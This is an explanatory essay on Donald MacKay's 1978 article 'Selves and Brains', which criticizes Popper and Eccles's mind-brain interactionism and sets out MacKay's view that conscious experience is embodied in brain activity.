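# Donald MacKay's "Selves and Brains": His 1978 Critique of Popper and Eccles on Mind and Brain

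## What did Popper and Eccles claim in "The Self and Its Brain"?

"Selves and Brains" is an eight-page article that the British physicist and brain scientist Donald MacKay published in the journal *Neuroscience* in 1978. It criticized *The Self and Its Brain*, published the year before, in which Karl Popper and John Eccles (1977) defended the view that a person's mind is distinct from the brain and acts on it. Norman (2004) notes in an Edinburgh doctoral thesis, *Mind, Body, and the Philosophical Theology of Donald M. MacKay*, that philosophers and scientists had been trying to get away from that view for nearly a century. Popper and Eccles's eminence brought it back into discussion, but few analytic philosophers agreed with them.

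### The three men

Popper (1902–1994) was a Viennese philosopher who spent most of his career at the London School of Economics and was best known for arguing that scientific theories can be refuted by a failed test but never proved. Eccles (1903–1997), an Australian neurophysiologist, shared the 1963 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine for work on how nerve cells excite and inhibit one another. He first believed that signals cross between cells electrically. According to Closer To Truth's online survey of their theory, *Popper and Eccles's Interactionist Dualism*, Eccles credited Popper's philosophy with teaching him to welcome the experiments that proved him wrong.

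MacKay (1922–1987) came to brain research from electronics. After a degree at St Andrews, he joined a wartime radar research group under the British Admiralty. Haas (1992), in *Donald MacCrimmon MacKay (1922-1987)*, quotes his account of designing artificial sense organs for the devices that aimed naval guns. He then took a doctorate in London on analogue computing, at a time when headlines were calling the first digital computers "electronic brains". MacKay felt sure that the brain was not a digital computer, and doubted that it was an analogue one in the usual sense. He began to wonder what kind of system it was, which put him on what he called a "slippery slope into brain research". In 1960 he moved to Keele to build a department where physicists, physiologists, psychologists and computer scientists studied vision, hearing and touch together.

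MacKay was also a devout evangelical Christian who wrote and lectured on his faith throughout his career. He had distrusted the idea of a soul separate from the body for decades, though many Christians have held it and Eccles, a Nobel laureate, defended something very like it. Norman quotes a 1953 paper in a Christian journal, in which MacKay warned that to "possess spirit" is not the same kind of possessing as to possess a watch.

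### Interactionism and the closed physical world

The mind-body problem is the question of how thoughts, feelings and decisions relate to the body, especially the brain. An anaesthetic stops experience, so what happens in the brain affects the mind. It also seems clear that a person who decides to raise an arm usually raises it because of that decision. Interactionism accepts both observations and holds that mind and brain are distinct and that each causes changes in the other. René Descartes gave the view its best-known form in the seventeenth century.

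The physical causes of raising an arm pose a problem for interactionism. The muscles contract because nerve impulses reach them, the impulses come from cells in the motor cortex, and those cells fire because other cells have excited them. If each of these events has a sufficient physical cause, no non-physical decision is needed to move the arm. This argument relies on causal closure, the principle that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. An interactionist has to deny this principle or accept that many bodily movements have two sufficient causes, one mental and one physical.

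Popper openly denied that the physical world is closed. In his chapter *Materialism Criticized*, he treated "the closedness of the physical World 1" as the defining feature of materialism. He stated it as a claim about explanation, namely that physical theories can and must explain physical processes entirely. This is stronger than causal closure, because someone could accept that every bodily movement has a physical cause and still think that a purely physical account leaves out something true and important about the movement. MacKay later took roughly this position.

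Popper sorted materialists into four groups, all of which treat World 1 as closed, and used a visit to the dentist to tell them apart. A man damages a tooth, feels pain, telephones for an appointment and goes. Radical materialists hold that only physical events occur, including the sounds he makes into the telephone, and that there are no experiences. Panpsychists hold that these physical events also have an inner side, and that all matter has some faint version of it. Epiphenomenalists hold that only creatures with minds have an inner side and that it causes nothing, so the pain plays no part in sending the man to the dentist. Identity theorists, whose view Popper considered the most influential of the day, hold that the pain does help to send him there, because it is itself a brain process.

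Popper staked much on refuting the principle that World 1 is a closed world in which physical theories must explain physical processes. The reviewer for The New York Review of Books, who admired the book, mistakenly attributed this principle to Popper and Eccles in November 1979.

### Popper's three Worlds

Popper's case rests on a division of reality into three worlds, which he summarised for a general audience in April 1978 (Popper, 1978, *Three Worlds*). World 1 contains physical things such as stones, stars, animals and radiation. World 2 contains mental states such as pains, perceptions and decisions. World 3 contains the products of human minds, such as languages, theories, symphonies and proofs. A printed copy of *Hamlet* belongs to World 1, a reader's experience of it to World 2, and the play itself to World 3. Popper calls the printed copies and the performances "embodiments" of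 the play. MacKay used the same word for a different relation, between conscious experience and brain activity.

Popper tested whether World 3 is real by a standard he took from his materialist opponents, whom he also called physicalists. They accept magnetic fields as real because fields act on things people can see and handle. Popper argued that theories meet the same standard, since people have used them to change the physical world far more than they have used screwdrivers. But a theory cannot move matter directly. Special relativity contributed to the atom bomb only because physicists took an interest in it, worked out its consequences and understood them. World 3 therefore acts on World 1 through World 2, and as far as Popper knew, only in that way. If both claims are right, minds affect the physical world and World 1 is open.

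Popper knew a materialist would answer that the theory itself had no effects, and that only the brains and papers carrying it did. His best reply was the example of the German logician Gottlob Frege. Frege had finished his treatise on the foundations of arithmetic, and part of it was in print, when a letter from Bertrand Russell led him to see that it contained a contradiction. The contradiction had been in Frege's theory for years, though nobody had thought of it and no one's brain had disposed him to say that the theory was inconsistent. Frege was badly shaken and wrote that arithmetic was tottering. Popper argued that the logical fact, once Frege's mind had grasped it, helped cause him to put ink on paper.

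The Frege story makes a good case that a theory has properties nobody has yet thought of, but it is a weaker argument against closure. Russell's letter was a physical object, and a physicalist can say that Frege's brain processed its contents by physical steps, much as a machine can check a proof and report an error. Popper conceded in the 1978 lecture that computers can draw out the logical consequences of a theory. He added that they can do so only because people have built and programmed them. That is true, but it leaves open whether those people's understanding is anything more than what their brains do.

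His other main argument comes from evolution. The Victorian biologist Thomas Huxley had compared consciousness to the whistle of a steam engine, which accompanies the engine's work but does not affect its machinery. In the book's section on *Epiphenomenalism*, Popper replied that Huxley, of all people, should have seen the problem with this view. Natural selection favours traits that help an animal to survive and breed, and mental processes look like such traits. Pain, for instance, serves as a warning. If pain had no effect on behaviour, selection could not have favoured it, and it would be a mystery why it corresponds to bodily damage. Popper concluded that a Darwinian should treat the mind as something like a bodily organ that evolved because of what it does.

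Closer To Truth traces earlier versions of this argument to William James and George Romanes, and calls it a real problem that defenders of closure still have to answer. The problem is harder for epiphenomenalists than for identity theorists. An epiphenomenalist can say that consciousness is a by-product of something selection favoured, as the sound of the heartbeat is a by-product of the heart's pumping. That explains why there is some experience, but not why injuries hurt and food pleases rather than the reverse. An identity theorist can say that if pain is a brain process, it has all the effects of that process, so selection can act on it. Popper objected that on this view the mental description adds nothing to the evolutionary explanation. Even if he was right, that doesn't show that a mind acts on the brain from outside.

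### Eccles's liaison brain

Popper said little about where or how a mind might act on nerve cells, but Eccles tried to explain both. He started from the anatomy of the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, whose nerve cells are grouped into small vertical columns, or modules. At any moment a great many modules are active, each with its own pattern of firing. Eccles described some of them as "open", meaning open to influence from the mind. He called the regions of cortex where this contact takes place the "liaison brain" and placed them mainly in the dominant hemisphere, usually the left, which handles language. He relied here on studies of split-brain patients, whose hemispheres surgeons had disconnected.

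In Eccles's statement of the hypothesis, reproduced on the web page *Self-Conscious Mind*, the self-conscious mind scans the modules of the liaison brain and reads out their activity. It selects among them according to its interest, a process we know as attention, and from moment to moment combines what it has selected into a single experience. It then acts back on the modules, "modifying the dynamic spatiotemporal patterns of the neural events". In a later article, *The Effect of Silent Thinking on the Cerebral Cortex*, Eccles wrote that the mind interacts with the liaison areas both "in receiving and in giving".

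Someone looking at a red ball rolling across a floor sees one moving object, though cells in separate parts of the cortex respond to its colour, shape and motion. Eccles knew of no place where the brain combines these responses, and inferred that the self-conscious mind does it. This is the most distinctive part of the theory. Neuroscientists still work on the puzzle, which they call the binding problem. But the lack of a known physical mechanism in 1977 was weak evidence for a non-physical one, particularly as Eccles could not explain how the mind combines the responses either.

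He also drew on two findings about timing. The first came from the German neurologists Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke, who in the 1960s recorded the brain's electrical activity through the scalp while volunteers moved a hand or foot whenever they chose. They found a slow negative voltage that starts to build up roughly a second before the movement and reaches only 10 to 15 millionths of a volt. It is strongest over the motor area on the side opposite the moving limb, but it spreads widely over both hemispheres. It is larger when the person is engaged in the task and smaller when they are indifferent. *Readiness for Movement* (Kornhuber and Deecke, 1989) describes this readiness potential as the electrical sign that someone is planning, preparing and starting a voluntary act. Eccles took it as a sign of the mind acting on the brain. He held that the will exerts a faint influence over many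 modules at once, and that their activity gradually converges on the motor cells that drive the right muscles, which would explain why the build-up is so wide and slow.

The recordings fit that account and the idea that the brain prepares its own movements equally well, because recordings of neural activity from the scalp can't be used to tell whether anything non-physical started it. Later evidence was harder to reconcile with Eccles's view. In 1983 the American neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet reported that the readiness potential began about a third of a second before his volunteers were aware of deciding to move. If a conscious will produces the potential, the potential should not begin before the person is aware of the decision.

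The other finding came from Libet's earlier research on patients whose brains surgeons had exposed. He found that weak electrical stimulation of the sensory cortex had to continue for about half a second before the patient felt anything. Yet people do not experience a touch on the hand as coming half a second late. Libet proposed that the brain needs this time to produce the sensation, but that the person experiences it as having occurred at about the moment when the first signal from the skin reached the cortex. Eccles could think of no neural process that would backdate the sensation, and attributed this to the self-conscious mind. But the backdating may not need a special agent, since a brain may register an event late and still register it as having happened earlier, just as a letter written on Friday can describe what happened on Thursday.

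In *The Self-conscious Mind and the Brain* (1977), the central chapter of his part of the book, Eccles called his proposal "a very strong dualism" and admitted that it raised the most severe scientific problems at the boundary between matter and mind. He did not yet have a worked-out physical account of how the mind could change the firing of a cell. He later tried to supply one from quantum physics.

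### Where the two authors differed

The book has a part by each author and a third part containing twelve conversations, which they recorded in 1974 at the Villa Serbelloni in Italy. The reviewer for The New York Review of Books suspected that courtesy had led them to claim more agreement than they had. They did agree on the main point, that the self is distinct from the brain and controls it. On page 495 Popper says that the self plays on the brain "as a pianist plays on a piano". He also compares the self to someone at the controls of a car, and Eccles concurs.

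Popper and Eccles had different conceptions of the self. Popper thought a child develops a self, largely by learning a language and grasping theories, stories and other contents of World 3. He thought consciousness had emerged through evolution without supernatural help, and he did not believe in God. Eccles believed in God and held that a person might survive the death of the body, which Popper did not accept. Popper was also much more cautious about how the mind and brain interact, while Eccles committed himself to a particular kind of cortical module in a particular hemisphere.

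Popper's and Eccles's arguments also fit together less well than the friendly tone of their dialogues suggests. Popper's evolutionary argument works best if consciousness has a long animal history in which selection could shape it. Eccles built his theory for human beings, chiefly for the brain's language hemisphere, and regarded the role of a self-conscious mind in animals as debatable. If pain evolved because it helps animals survive, that only indirectly supports his claim that a self reads and directs activity in that hemisphere.

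### MacKay's article in *Neuroscience*

MacKay knew Eccles's thinking well before *The Self and Its Brain* appeared in 1977. He had contributed a chapter on the conscious control of action to *Brain and Conscious Experience* (1966), which Eccles edited after a conference at the Vatican. He replied to the 1977 book in a long article and put the comparison with the pianist on its second page.

In the passages that Norman quotes, MacKay calls Popper and Eccles "deeply and justly respected" for their contributions to science and its philosophy, and praises their grasp of both the ancient literature and the modern discoveries. He found Popper's discussion "austerely calm and scholarly" and thought Eccles more exuberant. He was harsher about the philosopher Mario Bunge, who had argued in the previous volume of the same journal for emergentist materialism, the view that mental states are brain states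 with properties that individual brain cells lack. MacKay accused Bunge of "hasty dogmatism" for dismissing rival theories in a line or two, and said that even Eccles at his most exuberant seemed undogmatic by comparison.

In "Selves and Brains", MacKay argued against both Popper and Eccles, whom he placed at one extreme, and Bunge, whom he placed at the other. He proposed his own account, that conscious experience is embodied in brain activity, as what Norman calls a "third option" between them.

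## What did MacKay mean by saying that the mind is embodied in the brain?

In "Selves and Brains", MacKay started from "our immediate experience of what it is like to be a person" (p. 601), which he thought both sides could accept. Part of that experience is that people think about what to do, decide, and quite often do it. MacKay called this "a fact I would be lying to deny". He therefore agreed with Popper and Eccles that thinking and deciding determine what people do, but disagreed about whether this requires one thing to act on another.

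When MacKay reused the passage with the phrase about lying in a paper he gave in 1982, he added that he was pointing to "obliged access" rather than the "privileged access" that philosophers argue about. He did not mean that people know their own minds perfectly. A man with toothache can't honestly say that nothing hurts, though he may be wrong about which tooth is bad.

### The I-story and the O-story

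MacKay liked to picture a very long blackboard with two columns. In the left column, a person writes truthful reports of experience, such as "I see a sheet of paper" or "I feel sorry for Joe". This is the I-story, where "I" stands for both the first person and "inside". The right column contains what an observer could say about the person's nervous system at the same moments, in terms of cells firing and connections changing. MacKay called this the O-story, for "outside" or "observer", and sometimes the brain-story.

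MacKay set out the link between the columns in January 1978 at a Cambridge symposium, published as Josephson and Ramachandran (1980), *Consciousness and the Physical World*. Brain scientists assume that no experience changes without some change in the brain. On that assumption, the part of the nervous system that matters for an experience is the part that must change if the experience changes. The nerves of the hand don't meet this condition, because damage to the cortex can abolish feeling in a hand whose nerves still work. MacKay expected only structures deep in the brain to meet it.

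The assumption does not hold in reverse. MacKay (1985) pointed out in *Machines, Brains, and Persons* that several different patterns of brain activity might go with exactly the same experience of seeing a sheet of paper. Suburo (2017), in *The Brain and the Self in the Comprehensive Realism of Donald M*, adds that one brain state could go with different experiences, but the assumption rules this out, since the experience could then change while the brain stayed the same. Philosophers now call this one-way dependence supervenience. Coghill (2023), in *Behind the eye*, finds it curious that nobody mentioned the resemblance to supervenience when MacKay took questions after his Gifford Lectures in Glasgow in 1986.

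MacKay called all this a "working assumption (and it is no more)". To show how strange it is, he imagined a surgeon who moves a woman's brain into a container on the table in front of her, keeping every connection intact with long cords. When she prods other objects on the table, even other brains, she only sees what happens to them. When she stimulates her own brain, she sees flashes or feels sick. If the surgeon then blocks the nerve connections to her body, the same stimulation should still give her the same experiences, provided it produces the same brain activity. MacKay thought that no advance in brain science could explain why this one lump of matter should be connected with her experience in this way. So he did not offer embodiment as an explanation of why brains give rise to experience at all.

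### Two descriptions of one set of events

MacKay held that the I-story and the O-story describe the same events from different standpoints. He often explained this with an advertising sign in which electric lamps spell out a message. An engineer can give a complete electrical account of the sign, including every wire and when each lamp lights, without mentioning the message. The message is not an extra part that the engineer has overlooked. In a 1954 talk, MacKay added that the terms of a question determine what kind of answer it needs. For example, an electrician can help if lamp 57 is out, but not if the advertisement is untrue.

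MacKay called such accounts complementary descriptions. Each is complete in its own terms, and neither replaces the other. He borrowed the term from the physicist Niels Bohr, who had used it for the wave and particle descriptions of light and matter, but MacKay's point was about logic and did not rely on quantum physics. He had worked out the main idea by 1952, when he read a paper to the Victoria Institute, a society concerned with Christianity and science. In the printed version, *From Mechanism to Mind* (MacKay, 1953), he argued that a description can be exhaustive without being exclusive. An account of a human action in terms of reasons and choices may be true even if a physical account of it leaves no physical gaps.

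MacKay called the opposite view, that the mind is nothing but the brain, "nothing-buttery". In *Man as a Mechanism*, MacKay (1960) imagined two mathematicians arguing over a figure on a blackboard when a visitor protests that there is nothing there but chalk. The visitor's eyes are as good as theirs, but he has not learned to see the chalk as geometry. In the same talk, MacKay explained that he did not say the chalk causes the figure because a cause and its effect are two events, and there is only one thing on the board. He said instead that the chalk "embodies" the figure. Nobody can alter the figure without moving some chalk, although somebody could draw the same figure in ink. A message on a sign made of lamps has the same one-way dependence, since it can't change unless the lamps do, even though a few bulbs can fail without changing it.

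Someone could misuse this idea to defend any two conflicting statements by calling them complementary. C. D. Curling, who heard the 1952 paper, told MacKay that the grounds for choosing between complementary descriptions needed more work. He said that physicists know when to speak of waves and when to speak of particles, and wondered whether anyone could make that kind of choice in other fields. MacKay gave a partial answer in 1968, using an example from geometry. Two points with the same coordinates in a plane can't be in different places unless there is a third dimension. Anyone who calls two descriptions complementary must therefore say how their standpoints differ.

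In the I-story, a person describes their own experience, and in the O-story, an observer describes that person's brain. The two stories need not conflict, because they are told from different standpoints, but this does not show that they are about the same events. An interactionist can accept both stories and hold that they describe two things that influence each other. MacKay preferred to say that there is only one set of events because this assumes less.

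### The calculator

MacKay often used the example of an electronic calculator solving an equation to show how a decision can determine an action. The lamp sign doesn't show this, because its message doesn't bring anything about.

Suppose the equation is x² − 5x + 6 = 0. The machine can use the quadratic formula. It works out 5² − 4 × 6 = 1, takes the square root, gets (5 + 1)/2 = 3 and (5 − 1)/2 = 2, and displays 2 and 3. If someone asks why it displays those numbers, a mathematician can answer that they are the roots of the equation. If the user enters 4 instead of 6, the display changes to 1 and 4. In this sense the equation determines the result. An engineer can answer the same question by tracing voltages from the keys to the display, and will find a sufficient electrical cause for each one and no point at which the equation itself diverts a current.

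MacKay pointed out that the circuit does not itself "have two roots" either. The existence of two roots affects the hardware, which may have to store two patterns of charge, but a pattern of charge is not a root. Better instruments would not help someone who opened the case to look for the roots, because the mistake is about language.

In 1985 MacKay used the example to separate two kinds of determination. A physical explanation traces how one force depends on another, as with the voltages, while an informational explanation traces how one form depends on another, as in the step from the equation to its roots. Coghill recalls a simpler example from the Gifford Lectures, an electric doorbell with its power supply indoors. When a visitor presses the button, information travels from the door to the bell, while energy travels from the supply out towards the door. Because the two can travel in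 opposite directions, explaining how one travels does not explain how the other does.

MacKay concluded from this that the words "cause" and "interaction" should link only items at the same level. Suppose a woman sees rain and picks up an umbrella. In the I-story, she picks it up because she has seen the rain. In the O-story, the muscles of her arm contract because light has reached her eyes and cells have fired in her cortex. Both accounts use "because" correctly. MacKay objected only to causal claims that cross levels, such as saying that her seeing the rain caused her muscles to contract, or that the firing cells caused her to see it.

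Under this rule, MacKay would have to treat an everyday remark such as "the wine made me cheerful" as shorthand for saying that the wine changed the brain and the changed brain activity embodied a cheerful mood. Both in 1960 and in a 1980 letter to *Neuroscience*, he called the link between levels "necessity" rather than causation, which is a strong word for a link that rests on a working assumption.

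### The supervisory system

In the calculator, the circuit embodies an equation. MacKay drew on control engineering to describe what he thought the brain embodies when someone is conscious. A thermostat switches the heating on or off by comparing a room's temperature with a target set by a person. An animal has to set its own targets and decide which matters most when they conflict. MacKay called whatever part of the nervous system does this the supervisory system. Below it, an organising level chooses actions and corrects them using information from the senses. In human beings, he suggested, the supervisory system also forms a picture of itself and evaluates its own evaluating, so that someone can think, "There I go making the same mistake as before".

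MacKay conjectured that conscious experience goes with the activity of the supervisory system. Other parts of the brain may be active without the person noticing, but a change that matters to this system will also be a change in experience. This fits the everyday observation that people stop noticing what they do once it becomes routine, and are most aware of themselves when they struggle with conflicting demands. It also fits the clinical evidence MacKay cited that damage to quite small structures deep in the brain can cause coma, while patients can lose large areas of cortex and remain conscious.

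Patients with split brains were a harder test. Roger Sperry, who studied many of them, thought that each had two separate streams of awareness. MacKay replied, in his chapter for Josephson and Ramachandran, that the surgeon cuts the main connection between the hemispheres but leaves the deep structures joined. One patient reportedly buttoned his trousers with one hand while unbuttoning them with the other. MacKay compared this to a quarrel in a subcommittee whose members still have the same boss. When experimenters showed something offensive only to the hemisphere that can't speak, the patient as a whole blushed or giggled and felt embarrassed without knowing why. MacKay and his wife Valerie later tested such patients themselves. According to Coghill, they got the two halves to compete up to a point, after which the halves acted together again.

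These findings support the idea that some evaluation remains shared. They don't show how many streams of experience there are, because a shared brainstem could make the whole body blush even if two streams existed above it. MacKay's claim that the mind is embodied in the brain doesn't depend on how many streams there are, or on whether he chose the right system. If experience went with some other kind of brain activity, he could still have said that this activity embodied it.

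MacKay applied the same account to machines. In 1985 he wrote that neither brains nor computers think, because thinking belongs to the I-story and only people do it. When an actor plays Macbeth, nobody supposes that a second conscious person is on the stage, and MacKay saw no better reason to suppose that a program which imitates conversation by following rules is conscious. But he left open the possibility of a conscious machine. He thought the right question was whether a system that people had built could embody a person's thinking as a brain does. He saw no technical reason to say that it could or that it couldn't, and he did not think that its artificial origin would rule it out.

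### Does the mind have anything to do?

If every movement of the body has a sufficient physical cause, the mind may seem to have nothing left to do. Popper had made this objection to epiphenomenalism, and MacKay knew that critics could make it against his own view. In 1952 he had already described how progress in physiology led people to whisper that mind might be a "mere epiphenomenon".

MacKay answered that epiphenomenalists treat a decision and the brain activity behind it as two events, while he treated them as one. They think the brain produces a decision that has no effects, like the whistle on Huxley's steam engine, which would run the same without it. On MacKay's view, nobody could remove the decision and leave the brain activity, because an observer who describes that activity is describing what he called "the very process of deliberate choice". If the person had decided differently,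 the brain activity would have been different, and so would the movement. In the 1980 letter, he called the relation between the decision and the brain activity "more intimate than that of cause-and-effect".

This answer works well for decisions, which depend on what a person knows and wants. The idea of form determining form explains how knowledge and goals can govern a body without any extra force. The answer is less convincing about feeling, because a critic can agree that the information carried by pain affects behaviour and still ask whether the feeling of pain does. An engineer can describe information and goals from outside, as with a thermostat, so they belong in the O-story. MacKay treated the flow of information in the brain as the correlate of experience. Suburo instead assigns the language of information to the I-story, which hides this difficulty.

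Ramachandran put a similar question to the physiologist Horace Barlow at the Cambridge symposium, saying that it was logically possible for brains to communicate actively "without consciousness ever coming into the picture". To answer this, MacKay had to rely on the claim that both stories describe the same events. Pointing out that experience never changes without a change in the brain would not have been enough, since an epiphenomenalist believes that too.

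### Is this the identity theory in other words?

That claim brings him close to the identity theorists, who hold that a pain is a brain process. MacKay rejected their view partly because of the language it requires. He thought it meaningless to say that a man's brain cells are in love when he is, or that they aren't. An identity theorist can easily reply that two expressions can differ in meaning and still refer to the same thing, as "the morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus. Calling a brain process sad may sound odd only because of how people have learned to talk.

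Thomas Ludwig, who explained MacKay's position sympathetically in 1997, offered a different argument. After seeing recordings of his own brain waves made by MacKay's laboratory, he pointed out that he had known nothing about the patterns they showed while he was thinking. He concluded that his thoughts were not just those patterns. This conclusion does not follow, because someone can know her neighbour well without knowing that he is the man who robbed the bank.

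MacKay's better argument was that different things can embody the same message. If several kinds of brain activity can accompany the same kind of experience, that kind of experience can't be identical with any one of them. This counts against the version of identity theory that equates each type of experience with one type of brain process, but not against a more modest version, which says only that each particular experience is some brain process or other. MacKay said in 1960 that the mental and the bodily are "a unity", and it is hard to find a disagreement on this point between him and the modest identity theorist.

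They do differ about what follows. MacKay thought that neither physical nor mental terms alone could fully describe what it is to be a conscious agent, and he gave the I-story some priority because scientists learn about brains only through their own experience. He also thought that a person could survive the loss of a particular brain. In the 1985 article he suggested that God could embody the same person again at the resurrection, although he doubted that a copy of someone's patterns of behaviour would be that person merely because the patterns matched.

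Even some of MacKay's admirers were dissatisfied with this in-between position. In *An I Behind the Eye*, a review of the published Gifford Lectures, Thorson (1992) found an "unresolved nexus" at the centre of MacKay's thought and called the result a very particular kind of dualism. MacKay would have accepted that there are two stories but denied that they describe two separate things. Thorson was right, though, that MacKay never explained what joins the stories, beyond saying that both are about the same events.

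### Where the calculator analogy fails

The calculator analogy makes embodiment look less mysterious than it is, because anyone can examine a calculator at both levels. A mathematician and an engineer can check each other's account of the machine, but nobody can check another person's toothache in that way. MacKay admitted in 1960 that no analogy for being a person is perfect, and that the relation between mind and brain is not as simple as that between geometry and chalk.

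A more serious difference is that a calculator's display means 2 and 3 only because its designers chose certain voltages to stand for certain numbers and its users read them that way. With another code, the same voltages could stand for letters or moves in a game. MacKay knew this about machines. Answering a question after the 1960 talk, he said that a computer handles only the "symbolic tokens of beliefs", so the question of whether they are true does not arise for it. In the Cambridge chapter, he declined to attribute consciousness to an automatic missile director and noted that its supervisory system is a human operator.

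Eccles could have replied that a machine whose output means something only to a person outside it is rather like a liaison brain whose activity a self-conscious mind reads. To avoid that comparison, MacKay needed a brain that does not require a reader. The supervisory system is his best candidate because it sets its own goals and uses signals to pursue them. What a signal means can then depend on what the system does with it. A hungry animal, for example, treats a smell as a sign of food whether or not anyone is watching. This gives the brain's signals a meaning that a calculator's lack, but it does not explain why the animal feels hungry.

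## Why did MacKay reject a mind that acts on the brain from outside?

MacKay agreed with Popper and Eccles that people's decisions affect what they do, but he didn't agree that this requires a separate mind. He argued against that inference in five steps on page 601 of "Selves and Brains".

1. A person's thinking and deciding sometimes determine what the person's body does.
2. The evidence about this is of two kinds, what the person can report and what an observer can record, and it takes two sets of categories to describe it.
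3. Interactionists infer that there are two entities, a mind and a brain, and that the mind acts on the brain.
4. One entity acting on another is not the only way in which one thing can determine another.
5. Steps 1 and 2 therefore do not establish that a separate mind acts on the brain.

In a passage Norman quotes, MacKay grants that there is "a genuine dualism both of data and categories". He then asks whether interaction between entities is the only available model of "determining", and answers, "Surely not."

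MacKay needs the embodiment view for step 4. The calculator shows that the step is true of machines, because an equation can determine a display without moving any current. To apply the step to people, he had to say that brain activity embodies a person's thinking in a comparable way. But he only had to show that this might be so, because one other possibility that fits the facts is enough to show that an inference fails.

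This makes MacKay's argument hard to attack. Doubting that embodiment accounts for the feeling of pain does not defend the inference, because step 1 is about thinking and deciding. However, a dualist could start a parallel inference from the fact that pain makes people pull their hands away from a flame, and embodiment would help MacKay less in answering it.

Popper and Eccles could also say that they never meant step 3 as a proof. They thought a separate mind was the best explanation of a wide range of facts. In that case, MacKay had offered a rival explanation, and the choice between the two depends on how well each explains the evidence.

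### What each side thought it had to deny

MacKay wrote that both sides of the dispute err less in what they affirm than "in what they think they must deny in order to affirm it" (p. 600).

Interactionists believe that people's decisions make a difference, and think this means brain science could never fully explain how people's bodies move. MacKay objected that this view "sets limits in principle to scientific explanation of human behaviour". Materialists of Bunge's kind believe that science has no such limits, and conclude that the only problem about the mind is how the brain is related to the rest of the body. MacKay wanted to hold that people's decisions make a difference and that science has no such limits, without accepting the conclusion either side drew.

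MacKay thought the interactionists were right to protect the fact in step 1, and with it what he called the "personal, moral and religious dimensions of human nature". In his view, if a juror votes to acquit, it makes sense to ask whether the evidence persuaded her, whatever physiologists find out about her brain. Someone who believed that her brain cells had settled the matter might think the question pointless.

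This diagnosis does not fit Popper very well. He thought he had shown that the physical world is open, because theories change it and can do so only through minds. He was therefore not denying that it is closed merely to make room for decisions. Telling him that decisions could be real even in a closed physical world would not have persuaded him unless MacKay could also answer this argument from World 3.

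### Gaps in the physical account

In his 1960 talk, MacKay had already warned against looking for the mind in whatever brain scientists could not yet explain. He estimated that only a tiny fraction of one per cent of what these scientists wanted to know about the brain was becoming clear, which left plenty of room for people to say that the mind operates in the rest. He told his Christian audience that they did not need to prove that the brain disobeys physical laws, and reminded them of the Christians who had fought biochemists in the previous century over whether chemistry could explain living processes.

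Anyone who argues for the mind from gaps in brain science makes belief in it depend on ignorance, so each new discovery counts against it. Eccles took this risk when he argued from the binding of perceptions and the backdating of sensations.

MacKay also doubted that the brain had any place where a separate mind could act on it. Earlier scientists had sometimes pictured the soul as a charioteer who pulls on loose ends in the brain. MacKay said that recent discoveries, "thin though they are", suggested that the important control links form closed loops, with no loose ends to pull. Evidence that thin could not support much, and even proof that the links form closed loops would not show that nothing else affects the signals in them.

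Better evidence in the same talk came from brain surgery. Surgeons sometimes apply a weak current to the exposed brain of a patient who is awake under local anaesthetic. At some points the patient's hand moves, and when the surgeon asks why he moved it, he says it moved itself. At other points he says "I'm thirsty" and treats the thirst as his own. An interactionist can easily explain the hand by saying that the current bypassed the mind. The thirst is harder to explain, because the current seems to have produced a want. Interactionists can allow for this, since they hold that the brain affects the mind, but the more of a person's wants the brain supplies, the less a separate mind has to contribute.

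In 1985 MacKay added that nobody had found any part of the human brain that works on different physiological principles from the other parts, or from the brains of lower animals. This is a problem for Eccles, who held that only certain modules are open to the mind, which gave physiologists some reason to expect a difference. It is less of a problem for a dualist who thinks the mind gives ordinary cells a slight push. MacKay explained in the same article that a typical brain cell's probability of firing changes continuously, depending on the timing of hundreds or thousands of incoming signals. A very small extra influence on such a cell would be hard to detect.

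### The autopilot

Popper had compared the self to a pianist at a piano and a driver at the controls of a car. MacKay best answered such comparisons in 1985, in a reply to Benjamin Libet's work on the readiness potential. He used the example of an aircraft's autopilot to consider the claim that people control their brains.

An autopilot controls an aircraft's altitude and speed. It compares the altitude measured by its instruments with the altitude it is supposed to keep, and moves the control surfaces to correct any difference. It does this through physical processes in its circuits. MacKay argued that it doesn't control those processes in the same sense, because it has no means of evaluating them and it is in them that it "has its own being as an evaluative controller". Similarly, a woman who reaches for a cup controls her arm, but not the brain activity in which her deciding to reach consists.

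Engineers could build an autopilot that checks its own circuits and switches to a spare when one fails. It would then control some of its internal processes, much as a tired man acts on his brain by drinking coffee. MacKay's point would still hold for the processes that did the checking, because the controller always consists of some processes that it does not control, however many monitors the engineers add.

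Eccles could fairly have objected that MacKay chose an aircraft with nobody on board. Most aircraft with an autopilot also have a pilot, who acts on the machinery from outside, and Eccles thought people were like that. The example shows what control amounts to if the controller is embodied in the machinery. It gives no independent reason to think that people are embodied in their brains in this way, so it supports step 4 of the 1978 argument but nothing beyond that step.

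### One person or two?

Eccles thought patients with split brains showed where the mind meets the brain. Surgeons treat some severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, a bundle of several hundred million nerve fibres that connects the two halves of the cortex. Roger Sperry and his colleagues tested these patients by flashing a word or picture to one side of the point they were looking at, or by putting an object in one hand where they couldn't see it. The right hemisphere receives what appears on the left and what the left hand feels, but usually only the left hemisphere can speak. When a picture appeared on the left, patients said they had seen nothing, but then picked out the matching object with their left hand. According to Corballis (2010), they also could not tell whether two shapes on opposite sides were the same. Sperry concluded that each half of the brain "seemed to have its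 own largely separate cognitive domain".

Eccles took these results to mean that the right hemisphere normally has to send its information to the liaison brain on the left. He suggested that any consciousness in the right hemisphere was like that of an animal that can't speak, which let him say that the patient still had one self. The British psychologist Oliver Zangwill had objected to this view in 1976. He said that the right hemisphere passes every usual test of consciousness except speech, and mentioned a patient who seemed no less a conscious human being after surgeons removed the whole left hemisphere.

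MacKay also believed that there was still one self, but he did not think a separate mind was needed to explain it. In his chapter for Josephson and Ramachandran, he argued that there are as many agents as there are independent systems that set goals and judge results. Suppose engineers build an automatic missile director in duplicate, for reliability, and link the two units. Cutting the links between their radar systems would still leave one director, provided a single evaluator decides what counts as being on target, but cutting every link would produce two. Conversely, one undivided computer can run two chess players that compete with each other.

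By this test, the operation does not make two people, because it does not divide the deep structures where MacKay placed the top of the supervisory system. He pointed out that Sperry's own results fitted this view. Attempts to set up conflicting emotions in the two halves at once had failed, and in many tests attention seemed to settle in one hemisphere while the other was suppressed. The philosopher Roland Puccetti had gone further than Sperry and argued that everyone has been two persons all along. MacKay replied that this would not follow even if an operation did produce two, just as cutting the missile director completely in half would not show that there had always been two directors.

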